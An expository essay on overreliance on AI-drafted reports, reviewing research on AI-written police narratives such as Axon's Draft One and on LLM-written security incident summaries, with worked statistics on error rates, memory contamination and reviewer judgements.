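A human witness who did not see something has to invent any detail about it, which takes effort and risks exposure. A language model can produce an exact time as easily as a vague phrase. This is an argument for treating detail from a model as weaker evidence than the same detail from a person. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument about polished prose, using signalling theory, which holds that a signal is trustworthy only if it is too hard to fake. Articulate writing used to require education and editing, so it was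 an imperfect sign of competence. The paper cites *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), on signalling in the labour market, for the claim that fluent writing takes almost no effort with generative AI.

The argument seems right about readers who know nothing about the tool, but details that are easy to produce can still be good evidence. Times are good evidence, for example, if the tool copies them from a server log and leaves them out when the log has none. If a tool instead fills in a time, a place and a name in every report because its template has a space for them, the details are no evidence. Details could even count against a report. If a certain kind of detail appeared in 60% of inaccurate reports and only 30% of accurate ones, the juror's 70% should fall to about 54%. An organisation can estimate these figures for its own tool by checking a sample of drafts against the records, but outside readers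 usually can't.

### Specific claims are easier to check

A specific claim is better than a vague one, even if a model wrote both, because it is easier to check. If a report says "The backup account logged in at 02:14 from an address in the finance office", an investigator can find out in a minute whether that is wrong. She might spend a day trying to confirm "attackers gained access overnight", which would be true of many different break-ins.

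Checking details can also justify more confidence in a report, even when they are so easy to produce that their presence alone might not. Suppose again that the reader is 70% confident that a report is sound. Details are right 95% of the time in sound reports and half of the time in unsound ones. She picks three at random, checks them and finds all three right. If the errors are independent within each kind of report, that result is almost seven times as likely for a sound report as for an unsound one (0.86 against 0.125), so her confidence should rise to about 94%.

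Specific details help a reader judge a report only if she can check them and does. Henderson and colleagues mention a theory that a concrete verb brings to mind an image that seems easy to verify. But a claim can seem verifiable to someone who has no way to verify it. For a manager with only the report, the exact time of a login is useful mainly if she can ask someone with the logs to confirm it. Specific claims may also draw an investigator's attention away from what the report omits.

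In *Your officers are already using AI for reports*, Dowd (2026), a retired police chief, warns of "polished inaccuracy" and tells police supervisors to send back any report that offers conclusions in place of details an officer observed. In his hypothetical example, a draft mentions a driver's nervous behaviour only vaguely. The sergeant checks the body camera footage and finds that the officer had noted shaking hands and glances at the centre console, which the draft left out. The advice is sensible, since models do fall back on stock phrases. But the sergeant found the omission by checking the footage. If supervisors simply demanded more detail, an officer could ask the model for it, and shaking hands are the kind of detail a model would invent for a nervous driver.

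### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

No recent experiment seems to have varied how much detail readers see in the same incident report while keeping its accuracy fixed. The closest ones vary something else, or vary accuracy while keeping the writing equally polished.

Zhang and colleagues prepared six academic summaries, some true and some false, about silk, matcha tea and quantum computing. The false ones contained invented details, such as a "Hua Dynasty" and a molecule called "Theanine-B", but matched the true ones in length, tone and scholarly style. The 81 participants, none of whom claimed expert knowledge of the topics, rated how factual each text was from 0 to 10. When the texts came without a label or any other aid, participants gave the false summaries an average of 6.28 and the true ones 5.78, a difference that could easily be chance.

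Zhang and colleagues call this the Fluency Trap, and one participant reported judging accuracy by how the text was "worded and flowed". But every summary was polished, so the experiment can't show that polish made people believe the false ones. People who know little about the history of silk might have believed a clumsily written fabrication just as readily. In this comparison, the true text was also always about quantum computing and the false ones were about silk or matcha, so a difference between topics could have hidden some ability to tell true from false.

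The choice of questions can by itself have a large effect on which answers people believe, because people can accept a false claim that fits a common misconception even when it isn't well written. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people who saw answers without explanations or sources agreed with 78.2% of the wrong ones and only 67.2% of the right ones. The researchers attribute this result to their deliberate choice of questions that most people get wrong.

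Models may persuade partly because they sound assertive. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that models' messages were longer than those of human persuaders, used more complex sentences, expressed more conviction and hedged less. Because these features occurred together, the comparison can't separate their effects. Length could explain some of the difference, since in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, length alone raised people's confidence. The complex sentences are also some evidence against the idea that models persuade by being easy to read. The models' advantage shrank over the course of the experiment, while the human persuaders' success stayed steady. People may have been getting used to the models' style, which would be consistent with the evidence that they can relearn what ease of reading means.

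Extra prose does not always raise trust. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compared plans from a language model with plans from a conventional planning program. Participants trusted the conventional program significantly more, which the paper attributes to its higher accuracy. Adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference to trust. The writing probably matters less when people can see for themselves whether a plan works, but few readers of incident reports can check the claims in them this way.

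Two other studies examine wording that makes a claim firmer or broader. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how models distort the certainty of claims when rewriting them. Participants compared a human-written scientific finding with a model's rewrite of it, without knowing which was which, and chose the one that sounded more confident. This isolates wording well, but it measures how confident a text sounds rather than how far people believe it. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compared general statements, such as "the drug reduces pain", with past-tense ones, such as "the drug reduced pain". Psychologists and biomedical researchers rated the general statements less credible than laypeople did, while ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 rated them more credible. The statements were not written by a model, but the result suggests that some experts notice when a summary claims more than a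 study showed.

Organisations can also use a model to review what another model has written, so models' own judgements matter too. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested how models weigh conflicting sources, and is the closest of these studies to a direct test of specific detail. Adding impossible statistics to a description of a sound method increased a source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid statistics did. Models picked the source as the most credible 76–100% of the time when it included impossible statistics, compared with 7–36% when it gave only minimal information. Jargon from the wrong field had almost no influence, so sounding technical was not enough. An automated reviewer with the same weakness would probably pass a report because of its precise figures, even when simple arithmetic could rule them out.

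## Police reports drafted by AI

Researchers have tested AI-drafted police reports on people who approve reports for a living, so this evidence is more relevant than results from trivia games or mock trials. Most of it concerns Draft One, a tool from Axon, an American company that makes body cameras and Tasers. Police Magazine's *Axon Introduces AI-Powered, Automated Police Reporting Tool* (2024) reported the company's claim at launch that officers in its trials saved about an hour of paperwork a day. Within a year, 326 police agencies were piloting the tool, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon staff.

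The officer who was at the scene edits and signs the AI's draft, and a supervisor approves it. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that a police report is often the only official account of an incident, and that it influences charges, detention before trial and plea bargains. If the officer misses an error, the prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges who read the report later are less able to find it, because they often have little other information.

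### From body camera to signed report

After an incident, the officer uploads the body camera footage. Speech recognition software turns the audio into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a narrative. The officer also enters the type of incident, how serious the charge is and whether she made an arrest. Kulkarni and colleagues write that the model does not use these entries, so that the draft reflects only the transcript and draws no conclusions about the suspect. *No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024), an independent trial of the tool, describes the draft as drawing on both the transcript and the officer's entries. Kulkarni and colleagues work at Axon and should know its product, though it may have changed between the two accounts. The difference matters because a model given an assault charge might produce wording that fits an assault.

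When the transcript lacks something the report needs, the model leaves an INSERT prompt for the officer to fill in. The officer can't submit the report until she has edited every prompt and signed with her full name. Departments can add further checks, such as planting absurd sentences in the draft for officers to remove. Nardi (2026) reported in *RCMP quietly testing AI-drafted reports from body camera audio* that the RCMP, Canada's national police force, requires officers in its pilot to change at least 10% of each draft.

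These steps require officers to edit the draft but don't ensure that they check it. An officer could change 10% of the words by rewording harmless sentences and leave a false one alone. INSERT prompts mark only the gaps that the model detected. The "Verify" prompts in Skitka's flight task had the same limitation.

ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes an Arizona case in which the officer declared the report "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". She could sign that statement honestly without replaying any footage, because it covers only whether the report matches her memory.

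### What audio leaves out

Draft One works from a transcript of speech, so it leaves out details the officer noticed, such as a suspect's raised hands, the smell of alcohol or a knife on the table, unless somebody mentions them. In the Just Science podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), funded by the US Department of Justice, former deputy police chief Christian Quinn argues that such non-verbal evidence is often worth more than words, especially when someone is lying.

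One remedy is for officers to talk more. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, trained the officers in Adams and colleagues' trial to say aloud what they saw and did, and to record a spoken summary. Earlier testing had shown that this made the drafts more accurate and detailed. Narrating also puts the officer's interpretation into the evidence. If an officer says "he's reaching for something", the model may write that he reached for something, even if the video doesn't show it.

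Background sound in the audio can also cause errors. In Heber City, Utah, Draft One wrote that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background. Almost anyone would have caught the mistake, and the officer editing the draft did, as Sims recounts in *That time when an AI police report hallucinated*. The Federation of American Scientists memo *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* points out that a different film could have produced a far more dangerous error.

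That memo also describes a less obvious error from a 2025 Carnegie Mellon University project that generated police reports with three kinds of AI. The source material for one assault case stated that the victim was not taken to a medical facility but gave no reason. The AI-generated report stated that the victim had refused to go, which a prosecutor might take to mean the injuries were minor.

*AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) cites an ABC News report of a worse error in an Australian test, where Draft One wrote that a person with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life. According to the officer who reviewed the footage, the woman said there had been "no threats or anything like that". A hidden gun and an earlier threat fit together well, as the motive and the killing did in Tversky and Kahneman's murder example,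 so someone with only the report would probably have believed both. The officer found the error because police were testing the tool on an old case and could compare the report with the footage.

These cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they include only errors that somebody caught, and absurd errors and errors in a deliberate test are the easiest to catch. A single rate for "AI police reports" would not mean much anyway, since the Carnegie Mellon project found that error rates differed between products and between types of report. A department can measure its own rate by checking AI-generated reports against video, and Boulder's police tried a monthly audit of this kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

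### Officers checking a draft against memory

An officer can check a draft against the footage or against her memory. Memory is quicker, but reading the draft can change it.

Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, tested how false information in an AI-generated report affects readers' memory and perceptions of an incident. The 432 participants first read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident, which stood in for an officer's own knowledge of events. A day later, they read an AI-generated report of the same incident, which was accurate for some participants and contained false information for others. They then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of the incident. The false information significantly impaired participants' memory and influenced their perceptions, especially among those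 who identified strongly with the police.

If the same thing happens to officers, a signature based on recollection is a weaker safeguard than it seems. An officer who has absorbed an error from the draft will find that the draft matches her memory, so she can sign it in good faith and repeat the error in court.

The effect on a real officer could be smaller or larger. Living through an incident probably leaves a stronger memory than reading a summary of one, and an officer can read a draft within minutes rather than a day later. But incidents are often stressful, and stress can make memory less reliable. Officers may also identify with the police more than most of the public do, and in this experiment the participants who identified most with the police were the most affected.

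Spearing and colleagues also tested two safeguards, active error-monitoring (reading the report to find mistakes) and watching the body camera footage. Their journal article calls the safeguards "largely effective", while their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes "partial protection". Both descriptions imply that the safeguards helped but some harm remained.

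An earlier study, *Believing is Seeing* (Jones, Crozier and Strange, 2017), gives less reason to rely on footage. In its two experiments, participants watched body camera footage, read an officer's misleading report, or did both. According to Discover Magazine, the report misled people even when the footage did not support it, and again more so if they identified with the police. People who have read a report may watch the video with it in mind.

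Both of Spearing's safeguards also require an officer to use them properly. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon asked experienced police officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of these errors. In one report, they overlooked a false statement that the suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. This was a university exercise, and the officers had no training in editing AI-generated text, so officers who check drafts about their own incidents may do better.

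One fix is for the officer to record her own account before she sees the draft. Ian Adams, the criminologist and former police officer who led the Manchester trial, recommends a similar approach on the Just Science podcast. The officer would start with an outline, notes or dictation, let the model put them in order, and then edit every sentence. He argues that officers remember a report they wrote better than one they only reviewed, which matters when a case reaches court a year later. He bases this on general research on memory and his own experience rather than on a test of officers using Draft One, but the claim is plausible. A separate account would also give a supervisor something to compare with the final report.

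Many people in policing expect officers to check less as they get used to the tool, which would be a familiar case of automation bias. At a 2026 conference of police chiefs, Eric Atstupenas, a lawyer for the Massachusetts chiefs' association, warned that an officer may check every detail of the first few drafts and then, after dozens of good ones, stop reading closely (Police1, *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*, 2026). Nobody seems to have tested this prediction by measuring how officers' checking changes over months of use.

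Some relaxation would be reasonable. An officer who has seen 50 good drafts in a row has learned something about the tool, though less than it may feel like. If each draft has a 6% chance of containing a serious error, and errors are independent, the chance of 50 clean drafts in a row is:

0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045

At the usual one-in-twenty threshold, a run of 50 clean drafts can only rule out error rates above about 6%. For an officer who writes 200 reports a year, a 6% rate would mean a dozen serious errors a year. She can also only count the errors she noticed, so if she checked the later drafts less carefully, the clean run is even weaker evidence of a low error rate.

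### Time saved and time spent checking

Departments buy Draft One mainly to save time, and the easiest way for an officer to save time with it is to check its drafts less. The best evidence on time is a trial by Adams and colleagues, who randomly assigned 42 Manchester officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, and measured the minutes between opening a report and submitting it. The ranges in the table come from their published standard errors.

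| Reports counted | Estimated effect of Draft One | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 29.7 minutes faster | 107 faster to 48 slower |
| All but the longest 5% | 2.9 minutes slower | 4 faster to 10 slower |
| Under four hours | 2.1 minutes slower | 6 faster to 10 slower |
| Under one hour | 0.4 minutes slower | 3 faster to 4 slower |

The researchers preregistered the analysis of all 755 reports, but its result is too imprecise to settle much. They had planned the trial around a standard deviation of 47 minutes, and a few reports with extremely long durations raised it to 519. With the longest 5% excluded, the data rule out an average saving of more than about four minutes on reports that otherwise took 47. The result for reports under an hour is of limited use because it could miss a saving. If Draft One had cut some reports from 70 minutes to 50, those reports would have moved into that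 group.

Analysing the logarithm of the durations, which avoids excluding any reports, showed that Draft One saved 2% of the time, with a range from 20% faster to 20% slower. A check on 6,084 reports from a whole year also found no significant effect. The trial contradicts the 82% saving claimed by an officer quoted in Axon's launch publicity, but a modest saving is still possible. The trial tested an early version in one city.

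Axon's own figures come from surveys by Kulkarni and colleagues, in which officers rated the drafts 4.46 out of 5 and estimated that the tool saved them 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual time. These results are more likely to differ from Manchester's because officers' impressions are unreliable than because Manchester's reports were unusually short, since the estimates imply a usual time of about 52 minutes, close to Manchester's historical average of 55. In a survey for the Manchester study, about half of the officers who had used Draft One said that it had saved them time, which Adams attributes to wishful thinking. Some of them may have been right, though, because the average saving can be near zero when some officers gain time and others lose it.

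Results elsewhere also conflict. Police1's *AI in Policing*, a press release, states that police in Fort Collins, Colorado, found a 67% reduction with Draft One, while police in Anchorage found no significant saving and decided not to use it.

Draft One did not save time partly because police reports involve a lot of data entry, which it doesn't do, and because many officers already use templates for common offences. According to Techdirt, a Manchester police lieutenant said that officers also had to remove irrelevant material from the drafts, fix errors and add facts the tool had missed. If so, the lack of a time saving was partly a good sign, because officers were doing the review that the tool depends on. If writing times later fell, a department could not tell from the times alone whether its officers had become more efficient or less careful.

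The case for Draft One rests on accuracy as well as speed, since officers forget things and ordinary reports can also contain errors and omissions. Murphy and O'Brien (2024), in *Cops are using AI to write reports*, interviewed Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City police sergeant whose draft arrived in eight seconds. He called it "100% accurate", and it included a fact he had not remembered. This is a benefit, since an officer working alone would have left the fact out. But Gilmore could not confirm it from memory, so he would need to replay the recording to know that the draft was right.

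A fair test would compare AI-assisted and ordinary reports with the footage and count the errors in each. So far, studies of report quality have asked experts for their opinions instead.

### Supervisors reading the finished report

Adams and colleagues followed up in 2026 with an experiment on supervisors. They recruited 92 police reviewers, all sergeants or above, who had been approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. The reviewers produced 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomised trial, without knowing which reports had involved AI. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80, according to the American Civil Liberties Union.

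The reviewers' guesses about which reports were AI-assisted were no better than chance (AUC 0.50). One reason may be that the finished reports mixed the tool's text with the officers' own. A review of Ferguson's article in Jotwell, a law journal, mentions a police department that found AI-generated reports hard to pick out for this reason. Police reports also tend to sound alike, whoever writes them.

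Failing to spot AI does not make someone a bad supervisor, because the job is to find problems in a report, whatever caused them. On that question, the results are less clear:

- On a composite of all the quality ratings, the two kinds of report did not differ.
- Reviewers rated AI-assisted reports significantly lower for accuracy (p = 0.038).
- AI-assisted reports also scored lower on every one of six separate dimensions (p = 0.031 on a sign test).
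- Reviewers approved about 22% of reports of each kind.

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if AI assistance made no difference. By convention, researchers call anything below 0.05 significant. But six dimensions give chance six opportunities. If AI made no difference to any of them and the ratings were independent, the probability that at least one would reach 0.038 is:

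1 − (1 − 0.038)⁶ ≈ 0.21

A result like the one for accuracy would therefore turn up by chance in about one such study in five. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, would require a p-value below 0.0083. That correction is stricter than necessary when ratings overlap, and it would not apply if the researchers had chosen accuracy as their main outcome in advance. Adams gives a good reason to care most about accuracy, since prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges depend on it.

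The sign test ignores the size of each difference and counts only its direction. If each of six ratings were equally likely to favour either kind of report, the probability that all six would point the same way is:

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031

The calculation treats the ratings as six separate coin tosses, but the same people made all six about the same reports. A reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down for clarity, completeness and accuracy together. In the extreme case, a single overall impression would determine every rating, so all six would always point the same way and their agreement would be no evidence.

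Axon's own study shows that the sign test can establish little. In that study, Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports under double-blind conditions. Each pair had one report written with Draft One and one written without it.

| Average score | Without Draft One | With Draft One |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 3.93 | 4.06 |
| Completeness | 3.73 | 3.83 |
| Neutrality | 4.12 | 4.13 |
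| Objectivity | 4.11 | 4.12 |
| Terminology | 3.97 | 4.20 |
| Coherence | 3.75 | 4.05 |

All six averages favour Draft One, so the same sign test would give p = 0.031 in the opposite direction. The differences in terminology (p = 0.033) and coherence (p = 0.019) are individually significant, but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for five categories. Axon also did not ask its experts to rate accuracy, so the two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. AI assistance could improve a report's terminology and coherence while making it slightly less accurate, but neither study provides strong evidence for the effect it suggests.

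The size of the accuracy effect is also uncertain. Adams describes it as a fall in perceived accuracy from roughly the 50th percentile to the 36th. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that is about 0.36 standard deviations, and a p-value of 0.038 implies a 95% range from 0.02 to 0.70. The true fall could be to the 49th percentile, which would be too small to notice, or to the 24th, which would be serious. A composite usually contains less random noise than any single rating, so if AI made reports worse in every respect, the composite should have been more likely to show it, but it showed no difference.

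The equal approval rates don't prove much either. If the evaluations were spread evenly, only about 89 concerned AI-assisted reports, and a gap of up to ten percentage points could have gone undetected. The abstract criticises supervisors for rating AI-assisted reports as less complete and then approving them anyway. "Anyway" seems too strong, because they turned down nearly four in five reports of each kind. The ACLU's opposite conclusion, that AI does not fool experienced police managers, is also too strong, because low ratings for perceived accuracy don't show that the managers found actual errors.

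The study's clearer finding about the writing itself is that the AI-assisted reports used longer words and were harder to read. Supervisors' ratings were not related to reading difficulty, whether measured by a standard readability formula or by how many rare letters the words contained. This gives some reassurance that smooth prose was not what swayed these supervisors, and the finding also shows that AI-written text is not always easier to read. Reading difficulty may matter more to a juror than to a sergeant with two decades of practice.

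### Prosecutors and judges

Some later readers reject all AI-assisted reports instead of judging each one. In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, which includes Seattle, told local police that it would not accept narratives produced with AI. It was the first prosecutor's office in the United States to publicly announce such a refusal, according to Fair and Just Prosecution's *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025). The policy covers general chatbots such as ChatGPT as well as Draft One.

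The memo, which GeekWire obtained, describes an "otherwise excellent report" that mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. Its writer, chief deputy prosecutor Daniel Clark, thought a reviewing officer could easily miss such an error with so much material to review on deadline. He worried that the officer would then testify that the report was accurate and the defence would prove her wrong. Even an error unrelated to who committed the crime can make a jury doubt everything else she says. The Federation of American Scientists adds that defence lawyers can raise the mistake whenever she testifies for years afterwards.

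Refusing AI-drafted reports spares prosecutors from deciding how far to believe each one, but it gives up any benefits of the tool, such as capturing facts that an officer would have forgotten. It also depends on officers being honest about using AI, because if experienced supervisors can't recognise an AI-assisted report, prosecutors probably can't either.

ABC15 describes two cases in which Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, Arizona, had to decide how much weight to give an AI-assisted police report. In the first, police had used Draft One to write up a domestic disturbance. Fenzel found no probable cause for a felony assault charge because, according to the narrative, there were no specific threats and the suspect had not moved towards the alleged victim. He found probable cause for the lesser charges, but gave the evidence limited weight because he had little information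 about how much of the narrative came from AI.

The second case was an arrest for drunk driving, and the report came from a different tool, Truleo. It ended with a note that AI had helped write it and that all the facts came from the officer's own account. Fenzel could not tell which statements were the officer's and which were the model's, and he released the suspect. The order noted that the officer's original account, on which the narrative supposedly relied, was not in the file.

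## Security incident reports drafted by AI

Security analysts usually have an account written while the events were under way, which the Arizona court commissioner lacked. When an alert suggests that an intruder has entered a company's computers, an analyst opens a ticket and adds notes to it throughout the investigation. She then condenses the notes into a short summary for managers, auditors and lawyers, many of whom will never open the ticket.

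*Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a language model can write that summary. Most of the researchers work at Google, as did all 18 analysts who took part. Twelve of the analysts had more than ten years of experience with security incidents.

### Comparing summaries with the ticket open

The researchers picked 50 closed incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten from each of five common types. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, everything in each ticket except the summary an analyst had written at the time.

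Fifteen analysts then compared the model's summary with the original one, for up to 15 incidents each. They read the ticket in their everyday tools, chose the better of two unlabelled summaries and explained their choice. The table counts their preferences and the faults they mentioned in the AI summaries. (In coin mining, an attacker uses someone else's computer to produce cryptocurrency.)

| Incident type | Preferred human summary | Preferred AI summary | Cited an omission by the AI | Cited an inaccuracy by the AI |
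|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud intrusion | 29 | 14 | 10 | 22 |
| Coin mining | 21 | 22 | 11 | 18 |
| Credential exposure | 25 | 17 | 16 | 18 |
| Malware | 33 | 9 | 26 | 17 |
| Phishing | 20 | 21 | 10 | 14 |
| All 211 comparisons | 128 | 83 | 73 | 89 |

Analysts preferred the human summary in 61% of comparisons, and malware incidents account for more than half of its lead. Accuracy was the AI's clearest weakness. Analysts cited inaccuracies in the AI summary 89 times and in the human one 9 times. They also cited 73 omissions in the AI summary, but that count understates its completeness, because in 87 comparisons they credited it with relevant details, many of them missing from the human version.

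The prompt may have caused some of the omissions, because it limited the model to two or three nontechnical sentences for a junior colleague. Those limits are a poor fit for malware, where analysts wanted the technical details that show how serious an infection is.

The fault counts are also rough, because they come from analysts' explanations of their preferences and nobody checked every claim against the ticket. The researchers who sorted the explanations never saw the tickets, which were confidential. An analyst who liked the AI summary had little reason to mention a small mistake in it. When the researchers asked directly about corrections in a later task, analysts reported fixing at least one factual error in 44 of 75 AI drafts (59%) and adding at least a little detail to 54 (72%).

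Kramer and colleagues don't report how often analysts preferred a summary that contained an error. Analysts preferred 83 AI summaries, and based on the published counts, anywhere from none to 72 of those could have contained one. Preferring a summary with an error isn't necessarily a mistake, since a summary with one wrong detail can still be better than one that leaves out how the attacker got in. Whether the analyst noticed the error matters more, but the counts can't show that.

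### What a manager could not have noticed

The experiment measures how well experts judge a summary just after reading the ticket, not what a manager would believe with only the summary. But the errors that analysts described suggest that a manager would struggle to spot them, because none sounds odd. One AI summary implied that security software had stopped some malware before it ran, when the first stage had already run. Another gave an internal codename for the incident as the name of the malware. A third said that a project's owner was working to improve security, which a manager would hope to read but the ticket never mentioned.

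The omissions would have been just as hard to spot. In one case, an employee had exposed a key that gives access to a system. The person who wrote the human summary noted that there was no evidence that anyone had used the key, but the AI summary left this out. A manager reading the AI summary might have assumed that someone had used it, or not thought about the question.

Even the analysts saw only part of the evidence. A ticket consists largely of notes investigators write as they go, so it can contain abandoned theories and statements that later notes contradict. If an investigator misread a log and wrote the mistake down, both summaries could repeat it, and an analyst comparing them with the ticket would find nothing wrong.

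Suspicion of AI did not reliably help readers either. One analyst complained of "many hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written, apparently believing the model wrote it. Like the supervisors who reviewed police reports, this analyst could not tell from the text whether a person or an AI had written it.

### Editing an AI draft

In the second part of the study, analysts wrote summaries of incidents that were new to them, sometimes from a blank page and sometimes by editing an AI draft. Two other analysts compared 75 of the edited drafts with the original human summaries. They favoured the edited draft in 116 of their 150 judgements (77%), favoured the human summary in 17 and rated the two about equal in 17.

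This result is less favourable to AI than it looks. The original authors wrote their summaries during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors worked in an experiment with instructions listing what a good summary contains. The editors' summaries might have been better than the originals even without AI. The same group also wrote 67 summaries from scratch, which the researchers could have used to test this, but the final comparison did not include them. The edited drafts were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals. Some of the extra length was surely useful information, but Steyvers and colleagues found that people can also take length itself as a sign of accuracy.

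The AI drafts helped the writers modestly. They found editing easier than writing from scratch for 36 of the 75 drafts and harder for 13. Editing took an average of 250 seconds, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference could easily be due to chance. When asked whether AI drafts led to better summaries, five analysts said yes, five said writing from scratch was better, and three saw no difference. Several disliked having to check the drafts. One said that when the AI made things up, fixing the summary took longer than writing a new one.

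That complaint is relevant to overreliance because checking is the part of the job a tired analyst is most likely to skip. Kramer and colleagues warn that fatigue could let errors through, and they suggest that one or more analysts regularly review a sample of finished summaries. But they did not count the errors that remained after editing, so their results can't show how much analysts overrelied on the drafts.

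The earlier comparisons give some idea of how careful editors would need to be. Analysts cited inaccuracies in 89 AI summaries and 9 human ones. To bring the AI summaries down to the human level, editors would have to clear the errors from this share of the faulty drafts, without adding any of their own:

1 − 9/89 ≈ 0.90

Experts might manage 90% for a handful of summaries in an experiment, but that seems optimistic for the hundredth summary of the month. In Ashktorab and colleagues' experiment, people who had the source document still left invented material in their final text.

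### Error rates in newer models

Gemini 1.5 Flash is long out of date, so the study's error rates are best treated as historical. No published study seems to have repeated the comparison with a current model, but some 2026 benchmarks test related tasks.

*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026) gave 14 models raw logs instead of an analyst's notes. The researchers used a model to turn 90 published accounts of real outages and other failures into artificial logs, averaging 56,000 lines each. Each model under test had to write a summary with a timeline, a diagnosis and supporting evidence. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the summaries against reference answers, on a scale where 0.75 meant a good match. Sonnet 4.6 was also one of the 14 models under test. The best performer, GPT-5.4, averaged 0.73.

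The top models scored close to perfect on diagnosis. They did worse on the timeline and on supporting their claims with evidence, where scores levelled off between 0.7 and 0.8. The researchers found that GPT-5.4's summaries with the weakest support had mostly left out or misread critical evidence.

A report that gets the cause right but has unreliable details could easily mislead readers about how far to trust it. An engineer who sees the fix work has good reason to trust the diagnosis, but she might also trust a timeline that nobody checked. This is speculation, because the benchmark did not involve readers. The scoring models were not given the logs, so the scores depend on the quality of the reference answers. Real logs contain more irrelevant activity than the benchmark's logs, which could make the task harder. Models released since GPT-5.4 may do better.

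*CloudIR-Bench* (2026) gives models less information and asks them to infer the cause of a cloud outage from an incident report. The models often left out critical technical details and invented plausible causes. In one example, file uploads had failed because of a configuration change in a load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers. The model attributed the failure to a "backend service, API, or database". Its answer still scored well on standard automatic measures because they reward words shared with the correct answer, and the model had repeated the symptoms accurately. The accurate symptoms might also reassure a manager who recognised them.

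Developers can reduce unsupported statements by giving the model structured evidence and checking its draft against that evidence. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) used this approach to cut the share of unsupported claims from 32% to 8%. It tested Llama 2, a model from 2023, so neither figure shows how current models perform. The system accepts a report once 80% of its claims match the evidence, so an accepted report can still contain false claims. Fixed templates had a slightly lower rate of invented events than the system, but often left out critical evidence.

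### Reviewers who may have seen only the report

An earlier test at Google had the opposite result to the comparison by Kramer and colleagues. Google (2024) showed security teams 50 summaries by people and 50 by a language model without saying who wrote each one, and the teams rated the model's summaries 10% higher. Google did not report whether the teams read the incident records first. If they didn't, they would have been judging mainly structure and clarity. Kramer's analysts also liked the AI's writing, praising its readability 29 times and criticising it 5 times. The two tests may have differed in other ways, such as the prompt, so the contrast only suggests that access to the ticket affected the ratings.

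Google also found that the model made up most of the summary when a ticket contained very little information, so the company stopped using the model for inputs under 200 tokens. Without that rule, a manager could have received a normal-looking summary of an almost empty ticket.

Nate Pors, an incident commander at Cisco Talos, the network company's security research arm, described similar problems on the company's blog in 2026. Early adopters had given raw notes to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini and asked for technical reports. The results looked polished but often contained significant inaccuracies and strange conclusions. His team looked for the causes and found, among other problems, that the same request could produce different advice. After a data breach, a model might recommend a password reset for everyone in the organisation on one run and for only some people on another.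 A manager who receives only one report cannot know whether another run would have given different advice.

The team got better results by splitting the work into narrow prompts, limiting which sources the model could use and supplying a fixed template. They tested this on a report about a tabletop exercise, in which staff talk through how they would handle an imaginary attack. A peer reviewer, a professional editor and a manager then read the report as part of the usual quality checks, without knowing that AI had generated it. All three praised it, and the peer reviewer noted that it had far fewer typos and grammar mistakes than the average report.

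The three reviewers could check the grammar, layout and internal consistency, and use their experience to judge whether the recommendations made sense. They would have needed the notes or a memory of the exercise to tell whether the report described it accurately, and Cisco Talos does not mention that they had either. The company claims only that writing quality had not noticeably dropped, which is a fair conclusion from one report and three reviewers. It would be a mistake to treat their praise as evidence that the report was accurate, because research on processing fluency suggests that text can seem more credible when it is easy to read.

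The choice of report also made the test easier. The team picked a tabletop exercise partly because its author can verify the report at a glance. A forensic report on a real attack is full of timestamps and file paths that are hard to check by hand, and an undetected error in one could do the most harm.

Some of the errors the team found would be especially hard for an outsider to detect. When they edited several reports in one session, material from one report's notes appeared in another report, even after they had deleted the first set of notes. A leaked detail may be specific, realistic and true of a different client. The team therefore began using a new session for each prompt. They also tried using AI to proofread whole reports, but it caught fewer than half of the problems and gave different results on the same text, so they judged it unfit for real use.

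### Whether writing the report is part of the investigation

An AI-drafted report may misdescribe what investigators found. Lorin Hochstein, who writes about software failures on his blog Surfing Complexity, worries that AI drafting will also mean they understand less in the first place. In *I am dreading our LLM-written incident report future* (2026), he argues that engineers often think they understand an outage until they try to explain it in writing. Writing makes them test whether their explanation fits the evidence, which nobody has to do if a model writes the report.

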